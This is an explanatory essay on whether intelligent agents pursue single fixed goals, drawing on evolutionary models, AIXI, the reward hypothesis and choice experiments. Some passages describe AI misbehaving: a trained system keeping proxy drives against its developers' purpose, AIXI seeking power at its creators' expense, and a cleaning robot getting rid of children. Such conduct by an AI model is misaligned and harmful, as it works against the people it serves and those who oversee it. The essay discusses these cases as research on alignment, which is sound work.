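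In general, let m(s) be the average number of offspring per carrier when the shared conditions are s, and P(s) the probability of those conditions. Over the long run, selection favours the trait with the highest value of

Σ P(s) · ln m(s).

Independent luck averages out inside m(s), before we take the logarithm, but shared luck doesn't. The risky trait has a value of 0.69 (ln 2) with independent luck and 0.55 (½ ln 1 + ½ ln 3) with shared luck, while the safe trait has a value of 0.59 (ln 1.8).

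A single carrier of the risky trait faces the same odds in both cases: 1 offspring or 3, with probability ½ each. If it maximised the expected utility of its own number of offspring, it would have to rank the two traits the same way in both. To favour the risky one, it would need

½u(1) + ½u(3) > u(1.8),

and to favour the safe one, the opposite. No function u satisfies both conditions. Expected utility works well for independent luck, where Robson and Robalino show that selection favours maximising the expected number of offspring. When luck is shared, they conclude, preferences may have to depend on what happens to others.

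The same arithmetic can favour a creature that chooses at random. Suppose luck is shared and each carrier of a third trait takes the risky option with probability 0.375 and the safe one otherwise. These carriers average 0.375 × 3 + 0.625 × 1.8 = 2.25 offspring in a good season and 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 1.8 = 1.5 in a bad one. Their population multiplies by √(2.25 × 1.5), or about 1.84, per generation, which is faster than either the safe or the risky carriers. Selection here favours a mixture that an agent maximising expected utility over its own outcomes would never rank above both options, because for such an agent the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its ingredients.

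We could try to save the theory by describing outcomes more fully, so that having one offspring when everyone else has three counts as a different outcome from having one when everyone else has one. The creature's utility would then depend on what happens to others as well as to itself. This redescription is more interesting than most, because we can work out from the model in advance which difference should matter.

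How much the difference between shared and independent risk matters depends on how a population grows. Robson and Robalino report that in a 2013 model by Robatto and Szentes, the difference disappears if births happen continuously and the rates of birth and death don't depend on age. This is because continuous growth happens in very small steps, and the difference shrinks with the size of the step. If a population grows by 0 or 2 per cent with equal odds, the shared-risk rate is √1.02, or about 1.00995, close to the plain average of 1.01. In 2019 Robson and Samuelson showed that the difference generally returns when birth and death rates depend on age, as they do in humans, though shared risk isn't always the worse kind.

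Robson and Robalino also describe 2024 experiments by Oprea and Robalino, which found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently, even when they share the risk only with the other people in the laboratory. The result is impressive because the model predicted a distinction few people would have thought to look for. But strangers in a laboratory are not an evolving population, and people might care about sharing a risk for other reasons, such as how they would feel about doing worse than everyone else.

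### Is evolution a guide to other minds?

Some writers on AI treat human evolution as a warning about training. Nate Soares argued that apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, not because they understood that these led to reproduction. When their descendants became able to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their aim. A machine might likewise acquire drives that serve its makers' purpose during training but no longer serve it once the machine becomes more capable.

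Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), thinks the example shows the opposite. He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and by this measure humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led creatures away from reproduction, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose members had stopped having children, but we find none. In his view, evolution gave humans many overlapping motives that together kept them reproducing, and it doesn't matter that fitness is not among them. He adds that some people do seem to aim at something like fitness, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines.

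One commenter replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than their neighbours, but harms the common food supply, so that everyone has fewer offspring as it spreads. The carriers still have more offspring than the others, so the gene takes over even if the population shrinks or dies out. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, although it would have made the population larger. By this standard, people don't do all they could for their genes, because they know how to have more children and often choose not to.

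Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, so a population ruined by such a gene may lose out to others. The commenter agreed that this happens but thought that selection acts almost entirely within populations. Tooby and Cosmides likewise define an adaptation by comparing it with alternative designs in the same population. Another participant expected selection to correct modern habits eventually, as people who want many children replace those who don't. That may happen, but it would change what later generations want without making anyone alive today adopt the aim of reproducing.

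Cannell is right that human intelligence has not so far been a disaster for human genes. The absence of ruined cities built by other species is weaker evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build them. Cannell and his critics agree that selection by one criterion produced very capable humans with many wants, who did not adopt that criterion as their goal when they came to understand it. They disagree about whether to call this a failure.

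The economists' models suggest one reason machines might turn out differently. In Rayo and Robson's model, fitness is the best thing for an animal to want if the animal has all the information behind its own design. An animal can't learn from its genes why sugar mattered to its ancestors, but developers can tell a language model what they want in plain words. That removes one of the reasons for giving an agent many separate wants. But Rayo and Robson's model only shows which finished design is best. Training, like selection, alters an existing system, so a system that first learned to pursue things that merely went along with its developers' purpose may keep pursuing them even after it can understand that purpose.

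## Intelligence defined as reward maximisation, and the limits of computation

Some computer scientists include the pursuit of a goal in their definition of intelligence. Under that definition, all intelligent agents pursue goals, so the claim needs no evidence from evolution or from anyone's choices. But we can't learn from a definition what the capable minds around us are like, and researchers who take seriously the time and computation that thinking requires have defined rationality and intelligence in other ways.

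### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They collected informal definitions from experts, took the common idea to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns $1 if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

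The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which the model treats as a rule giving the probability of each action after each possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after each history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
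- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight by halving an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose a specialist earns the maximum reward of 1 in an environment that takes 30 bits to describe, and nothing in any other. Its score is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. An agent that earns only 0.01 in a 10-bit environment scores 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰, which is more than ten thousand times as much. This is why Deep Blue gets a very low score despite playing chess superbly.

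Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect a reasonable choice of language to change the length of a description by only a small constant, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

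They include a goal in the definition because they think the intelligence of an agent without one would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit it to one task, and many agents don't understand language well enough for us to explain a new one. So they use reward, as an animal trainer does. In a narrow sense a dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can use treats to teach it many tricks.

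This reasoning explains why a tester needs a reward, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires one. A mathematician who found the coin game dull and spent the session thinking about prime numbers would score badly, yet we could observe her intelligence by reading her proofs. So Legg and Hutter's score combines how capable an agent is with how much it cares about the reward.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI first gives each environment μ in the set a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). As observations arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced them. Suppose one environment starts at 1/1024 and a more complex one at 1/4096, and the next observation has probability 1/8 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other. The weights become 1/8192 and 1/4096, so the complex environment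 is now rated twice as likely. AIXI then evaluates every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the environments.

Looking ahead matters even in very simple environments. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Resting for the first two steps earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

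Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. But nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, searching through all possible futures would be infeasible. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

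AIXI is close to a pure fixed-goal agent, because learning changes its predictions but never its aim of collecting reward. It ranks as the most intelligent agent because Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as expected reward, so its rank is no evidence that agents become more like AIXI as they grow more capable. Their definition also doesn't restrict how an agent works inside, so a creature with a dozen competing drives would score highly if those drives led it to earn a lot of reward in many environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how well humans would score, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher.

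### From reward to utility

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They argue that the original AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, even at its creators' expense, and that it would be useful for people to choose an agent's goal directly. In their version, a utility function assigns a value to the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and the environment need not send rewards.

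The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Otherwise there may be no best thing to do. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing is worth 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

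AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what will happen next. Another difficulty is that some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. We could treat the point where the predictions stop as the agent's death, or just as the end of what that hypothesis can predict.

The choice can reverse what the agent does. Take an environment with a safe action and a risky one, where rewards at successive steps are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, so repeating it is worth 1 in total. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictions stop before the agent receives it. If stopping means death, repeating the risky action is worth only 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe one. If stopping means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent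 that assumes the worst reward the environment could give. Here that is 1 per step, which raises the value of the risky action to 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the predictions tend to stop when the agent dies, and they don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism. Someone still has to decide how the agent should value futures its hypotheses don't describe.

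The new version covers far more goals than the old one, but it still gives the agent a single utility function that never changes. It also has the problem that utility functions over histories can fit any behaviour. If the twitching robot's points shrink quickly enough from one step to the next, its utility function is continuous, and an AIXI with that function would do nothing but twitch.

### Is reward enough?

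Reinforcement learning trains an agent to accumulate a scalar reward, a single number that it receives at each step. According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of such a number.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton similarly proposed that we can understand perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence as means of maximising reward. Their example is a robot that tries to keep a kitchen as clean as possible. It must tell clean dishes from dirty ones and remember where things are. It would also benefit from following conversations, so that it can predict the next mess, and from persuading children to be tidier.

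Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot might instead get rid of the dishes, the pets and the children. To prevent this, its designers would have to tell it what it must never do, since they can't let it learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. They would also have to decide how it should balance conflicting aims when time is short. Glukhov concludes that much of the system's intelligence comes from the people who design the reward.

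This is a good objection to the idea that a simple reward will produce the behaviour we want. It is less effective against the claim about abilities, because a robot that emptied the house of people would also need to perceive, remember and plan. But Glukhov's point about the designers limits what the hypothesis explains. If a reward has to include everything people know about good behaviour in a kitchen, maximising it explains only part of how the robot comes to behave well.

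Glukhov also gives examples of people who don't seem to maximise reward. Many criminals would earn more over their lives in other work, and most innovators capture little of the value they create. These examples only show that people don't maximise income, and Silver and his colleagues could reply that people find other things rewarding. Glukhov anticipates this reply and says that once an entrepreneur's reward includes a sense of calling and personal fulfilment, we can no longer identify what she is maximising. His better argument is that someone would have to start many companies to learn by trial and error what starting one is worth. Most people can't do this, so they rely on habits, norms and rules of thumb.

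Silver and his colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments, because their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted that animals have internal states, and denied only that these states are the main explanation of behaviour.

Even if a reward could produce every ability, the resulting agent might not aim at reward, just as most people don't aim at fitness.

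### A task no reward can express

The reward hypothesis is precise enough to test mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the agent's action in it. They found a task with just two states and two actions that no such reward can express. The agent must choose each action in exactly one state. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, the task becomes acting the same way in both.

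Imagine a referee who takes charge of one match on the north pitch and one on the south pitch each week, and can be strict or lenient in each. We don't mind which she is, as long as she treats both pitches alike. Let a and b be the rewards for being strict and lenient on the north pitch, and c and d the rewards for being strict and lenient on the south pitch. Her four policies earn:

| North pitch | South pitch | Weekly reward | Acceptable? |
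|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | a + c | Yes |
| Lenient | Lenient | b + d | Yes |
| Strict | Lenient | a + d | No |
| Lenient | Strict | b + c | No |

The two consistent policies are acceptable and the two inconsistent ones are not, but each pair earns a total of a + b + c + d. If each consistent policy earns 10, the inconsistent policies also earn 20 between them, so either both earn 10 or one earns more than 10. So no choice of a, b, c and d makes both consistent policies optimal and both inconsistent ones worse.

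We could easily make her always strict by rewarding strictness on both pitches. But we can't reward consistency itself, because the value of being strict on the south pitch depends on what she did on the north pitch. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, and Abel and colleagues say that no reward function works in their example, whatever the rules for moving between the two states.

Some other tasks can meet a looser standard, which requires only that every acceptable policy earn more reward than every unacceptable one. Suppose we accept any policy except being lenient on both pitches. If strictness earns 1 and leniency earns 0, the acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. This task still fails the stricter standard, because we can't make all three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth just as good. The consistent referee's task fails even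 the looser standard, because the two good policies can't both earn more than the two bad ones.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward when one exists and shows when none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in.

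### What richer rewards can do

The simplest repair is to count what the referee did in the previous match as part of her situation. We can then give her a reward of 1 for doing the same again and 0 for changing, so she gets the most reward by being consistent, whichever style she begins with.

Another repair is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can always pick out the acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no randomness. For the referee, we could keep two scores. Being strict on the north pitch adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second, and being strict on the south pitch does the opposite. We require that neither score end the week below zero. Both consistent policies finish with both scores at 0, while each inconsistent policy leaves one score at −1. The restriction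 to policies without randomness matters because a referee who tossed a coin before every match would average zero on both scores while being inconsistent half the time.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward can always express them, provided it can depend on the whole history so far. The reward at each step is the change in the history's utility, so if the utility rises from 3 to 5, the agent receives 2. Over time, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

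A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t). If a concert is worth 4 units more than a film, and γ is 0.9 for a train journey, then the journey followed by the concert must be worth 3.6 units more than the journey followed by the film. With all five conditions, the value of doing t and then having history h is

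u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t. Bowling and colleagues prove that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

Our preferences about the referee break the fifth condition. On its own, a strict match on the south pitch is no better or worse than a lenient one, so the difference in value is zero. But after a strict match on the north pitch, a strict match on the south pitch is better than a lenient one, and multiplying zero by γ can't produce this difference.

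Some goals break the original axioms instead. Suppose a company wants its taxis to save as much time as possible while keeping their average safety score at zero or above. Plan A saves 3 minutes and scores 0, plan B saves 5 minutes and scores −1, and plan C saves nothing and scores 1. The company prefers A to B because B is not safe enough. But if it uses C for half its trips, using A for the rest saves 1.5 minutes on average, while using B saves 2.5 minutes and still meets the safety limit. The company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with limits of this kind don't always count as goals under their assumptions.

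They also consider the objection that people often break the axioms. They answer that people's behaviour may fall short of their goals, and that the theorem assumes the goals themselves are rational. This is a fair description of what they proved, but it leaves open whether human goals satisfy the axioms. Someone who thinks happiness and justice are incomparable doesn't have complete preferences, so no scalar reward can express what she wants without ranking the two.

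*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives this example and recommends treating scalar reward as one of several languages for describing goals. It also observes that the field has standard mathematical models of environments but none of agents. Researchers usually think of learning as searching for the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop, but many agents have to keep adapting.

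### Good enough decisions

So far the agent has been a rule that gives an action for every history, however long the rule takes to apply. With 2 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are 20²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about 10²⁶. Any real agent has to choose without considering most of them. Bounded rationality is the study of how to decide well with limited time, memory, information and computing power.

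Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, began this work in the 1950s. He proposed that people often satisfice, which means they take the first option they find that meets some standard. In one of his examples, a person selling a house sets a price and accepts an offer that reaches it. The seller may raise that price if good offers come easily, or lower it if none come.

Satisficing can be the best policy once we count the cost of searching. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount between £200,000 and £240,000, and each week of waiting costs £1,250. If the seller has an offer of £230,000, next week's has a one in four chance of being higher, by £5,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worth ¼ × £5,000 = £1,250, the same as it costs. The seller should accept anything above £230,000 and refuse anything below it. But calculating this threshold requires knowing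 the range of offers and how likely each one is. Simon's seller may know neither, and can still set a price and adjust it.

In a 1956 paper, Simon showed how little calculation a creature might need to survive. His imagined creature wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it. If one place in 10,000 has food and each move brings 1,000 new places into view, the chance of seeing no food in 100 moves is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. A creature that can store enough energy for 100 moves will almost never starve. Simon argued that such a creature could meet several needs in turn without a utility function that compares them, because it has enough time for all of them. In a harsher environment, where looking for water might mean missing a meal, it would need some way to choose between its needs.

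### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a stricter standard in the 1990s, which they called bounded optimality. Instead of asking which action is best, they ask which program would do best if we ran it on a given machine. In symbols, the best program is the l that maximises

V(Agent(l, M), E, U),

where M is the machine, Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running l on M, E is the class of environments it will face, and U is the utility function by which we judge the results. V is the expected utility of that behaviour.

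Suppose a machine sorts letters as they pass on a belt, one every half second. One program reads 99 per cent of addresses correctly but takes a full second for each, so it misses every other letter and sorts 49.5 per cent of the post correctly. Another takes 0.4 seconds and reads 90 per cent correctly, so it sorts 90 per cent. The faster program is better for this machine, even though it makes more mistakes on the letters it reads. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program would be better, because it could read every letter and sort 99 per cent correctly.

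The sorting program need not contain U or calculate an expected utility. The engineers use U to compare programs, and the best one might be just a list of rules. It might even have circular preferences, if spending time to remove the cycle would reduce U more than the occasional loss does. Bales makes a similar point about the drawbacks of coherence. Bounded optimality therefore keeps a single standard of success, but doesn't require the agent to apply it to each choice.

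The best program may be much harder to find than a good action, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine, however hard the problems become. Engineers can search for a good sorting program by comparing candidates, but natural selection only acts on variations of existing animals, so a person's brain could fall well short of the best program for its size. It is also less clear where U comes from for a person. The post office can state what it wants from a sorting machine, but a person's decisions might be measured by her reproductive success, her employer's goals or her own goals, which can be quite different standards.

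### Thinking at a price

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people, calling it resource rationality. In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's 2020 version, a researcher assumes a goal, lists the mental strategies a person could use, and finds the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do.

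Suppose you have to choose the fuller of two jars, and each look has a 70 per cent chance of showing you the right one. If you look three times and go with the majority, your chance of being right rises to 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If the right choice earns 10 points and you lose half a point for each look, one look gives you 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 points on average and three looks give you 7.84 − 1.5 = 6.34. Looking once therefore scores higher, even though you make more mistakes. If the right choice earns 100 points, one look gives you 69.5 and three give you 76.9, so looking three times is better.

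On this account, when you look only once, you care about getting the right jar and are using your time well, though someone watching might think you were careless or didn't much mind which jar you got. You don't have to work out the best number of looks for every choice, which would itself take time, because you could have learned or inherited a habit of looking longer when more is at stake.

Like bounded optimality, this approach puts everything on a single scale by subtracting a penalty for thinking from the utility of the outcome. This helps to explain some mistakes, but it would fit almost any choice if we could set the penalty after seeing the choice. We therefore need to measure the penalty separately, or show that the same penalty predicts what people do in another task.

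### Learning without a goal of one's own

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, not as good performance. A programmer can give a system any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. If one student learns to solve a kind of puzzle after ten examples and another needs ten thousand, they may end up equally skilled, but the first has shown more intelligence. A fair measure must therefore account for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old.

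Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether one scale can cover every possible mind. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but no human body could cope with the surface of Venus. Human thinking is likewise general only within limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They also handle shapes in two dimensions better than in three, and can hardly handle four.

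He therefore proposes to measure machines against humans, using tasks that require only the knowledge people are born with. According to the psychological theory he adopts, this knowledge includes ideas about objects, small numbers, simple geometry, and agents that act to achieve goals. A system taking such a test may need to recognise that other things have goals, but it doesn't need any goal of its own beyond doing the task, because the tester decides what counts as success.

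A skilled learner could therefore have one fixed goal, many changing ones, or none that lasts beyond the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. It also warns that his tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, might measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, doubts that any single measure could be adequate. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he treats intelligence as open-ended and lists skill at achieving goals as only one of the qualities by which we might measure a mind, alongside joy, growth and choice.

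Chollet's definition doesn't show that an intelligent agent could manage without goals in everyday life. An examiner sets the questions for a student, but an animal has to work out for itself what to learn and when. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adapts his measure to living things by dividing the skill a system gains by the data, energy, development and time it uses, then multiplying by how well it keeps itself viable while learning. An animal that mastered a difficult puzzle but starved while doing so would score low. The animal would need to look after itself as it learned, but it could do this with either separate drives for food, warmth and safety or a single objective.

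## Choice experiments with people

Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people's choices satisfy the axioms. Most of their experiments use gambles for money, so that the experimenter and the participant can agree on the outcomes and probabilities beforehand.

### The Allais choices

Allais's problem consists of two choices, with prizes in French francs:

- Option A is 100 million francs for certain. Option B is a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
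- Option C is an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing. Option D is a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune. The same people often choose D over C because an extra 1 per cent chance of winning seems less important than a prize five times as large.

No utility function fits both answers. Let a be the utility of 100 million and b the utility of 500 million, and set the utility of nothing at 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. Someone who prefers A to B has

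a > 0.10b + 0.89a,

and subtracting 0.89a from both sides gives 0.11a > 0.10b. Someone who prefers D to C has 0.10b > 0.11a. These can't both be true, whatever a and b are.

Expected utility theory does allow for caution. If a = 9 and b = 10, then 0.11a is 0.99 and 0.10b is 1, so the person should choose B and D. If a = 9.5, the larger prize adds even less, and 0.11a is 1.045, so the person should choose A and C. A cautious person can therefore take the certain fortune, but must then also take C.

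Savage explained the conflict with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. By the independence axiom, they shouldn't affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

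A defender of the common answers can reply that drawing ticket 1 is worse under B than under D, because the person who chose B gave up a guaranteed fortune and regrets it. Suppose a = 9 and b = 10, and this regret lowers utility by 2 units. Then B is worth 1 + 8.01 − 0.02 = 8.99, which is less than the 9 units from A, while D is still worth more than C. The answers now fit a utility function, but only because we have split "nothing" into two outcomes. For this split to explain anything, we need evidence that people expect the regret and care about it.

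### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a different repair, prospect theory, in 1979. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. Each further £100 matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which give small probabilities too much influence and make certainty especially attractive.

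If a gamble gives x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, its value is typically

V = π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y),

where v is the value of a gain or loss and π is the decision weight. Suppose v is 10 for 100 million francs and 12 for 500 million, and the weights for 10, 11 and 89 per cent are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.80. Then A is worth 10 and B is worth 0.15 × 12 + 0.80 × 10 = 9.8, so the person takes A. C is worth 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 and D is worth 0.15 × 12 = 1.8, so the person takes D. B's two prizes have probabilities that add up to 0.99 but weights that add up to only 0.95, so its 1 per cent chance of nothing counts for more than it would under expected utility theory.

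Because the reference point can move, the wording of a choice can change what people choose. Suppose we give someone £1,000 and offer them either another £500 for certain or a coin flip for another £1,000. We give someone else £2,000, and they must either hand back £500 or flip a coin, handing back £1,000 if they lose and nothing if they win. Both people are choosing between £1,500 for certain and an even chance of £1,000 or £2,000. Prospect theory predicts that the first will usually take the certain amount and the second will usually gamble. No utility function over the final sums could lead one person to make both choices.

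Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on answers from students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The pooled results matched the original for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though most effects were weaker than in 1979. Ten of the comparisons matched the original in every country. The other three concerned the reflection effect, a tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses.

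Ruggeri and colleagues also looked at how each person answered related questions. Expected utility theory could account for about 44 per cent of these choices and prospect theory for 91 per cent. Prospect theory does better partly because it permits more combinations of answers. In a pair of questions like Allais's, expected utility theory permits two of the four possible combinations, and prospect theory permits those two and one more. Random answers would therefore fit expected utility theory half the time and prospect theory three quarters of the time. But people's actual answers fit expected utility theory less often than random answers would, and prospect theory clearly more often, so their departures from expected utility theory follow a pattern.

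The extra weight people give to losses depends on the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality describes experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which people did not give losses extra weight when the stakes were small or when they had many similar decisions to make.

Prospect theory competes with expected utility as a description of how people choose, but it also scores every gamble on one scale and predicts that people choose the one with the highest score. Its success is therefore evidence against the independence axiom and against stable values for final outcomes, but not evidence that people lack a common scale for comparing what they want.

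### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Cyclic preferences would be harder to reconcile with a common scale. Tversky reported in 1969 that he had found such cycles. He used five gambles, which the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, later repeated with prizes in 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
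| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores such a small difference will decide by the prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference between a and e is 4/24, which is harder to ignore, so the same person may choose e over a, making their choices circular.

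Tversky began with 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so he counted a participant as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues show that this way of counting can turn orderly preferences into a cycle. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds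 of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking every day. The company board votes in circles for the same reason, with three members in place of three days.

They therefore test a different condition. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking may vary, then the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z must satisfy

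P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague would fail if he chose the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. He fails even though he looks more orderly than the professor. His first two preferences each fail 10 per cent of the time, so both hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and he should choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often.

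Six of Tversky's eight participants broke this condition to some degree, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets that pooled many people's answers, and found significant violations in four. They then ran their own version of the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for inconsistency. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student violated the condition significantly in both sets of money gambles, and nobody did in the gambles for other prizes. In simulations, the test detected about 77 per cent of randomly chosen alternatives to their model, so it would probably have caught many violations if they had existed.

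However, even a person who flips a coin for every choice satisfies the condition, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Passing the test means that each answer could come from some utility function, possibly a different one every time. This is a weak result for anyone who wants to predict the next choice or who thinks people have one lasting objective.

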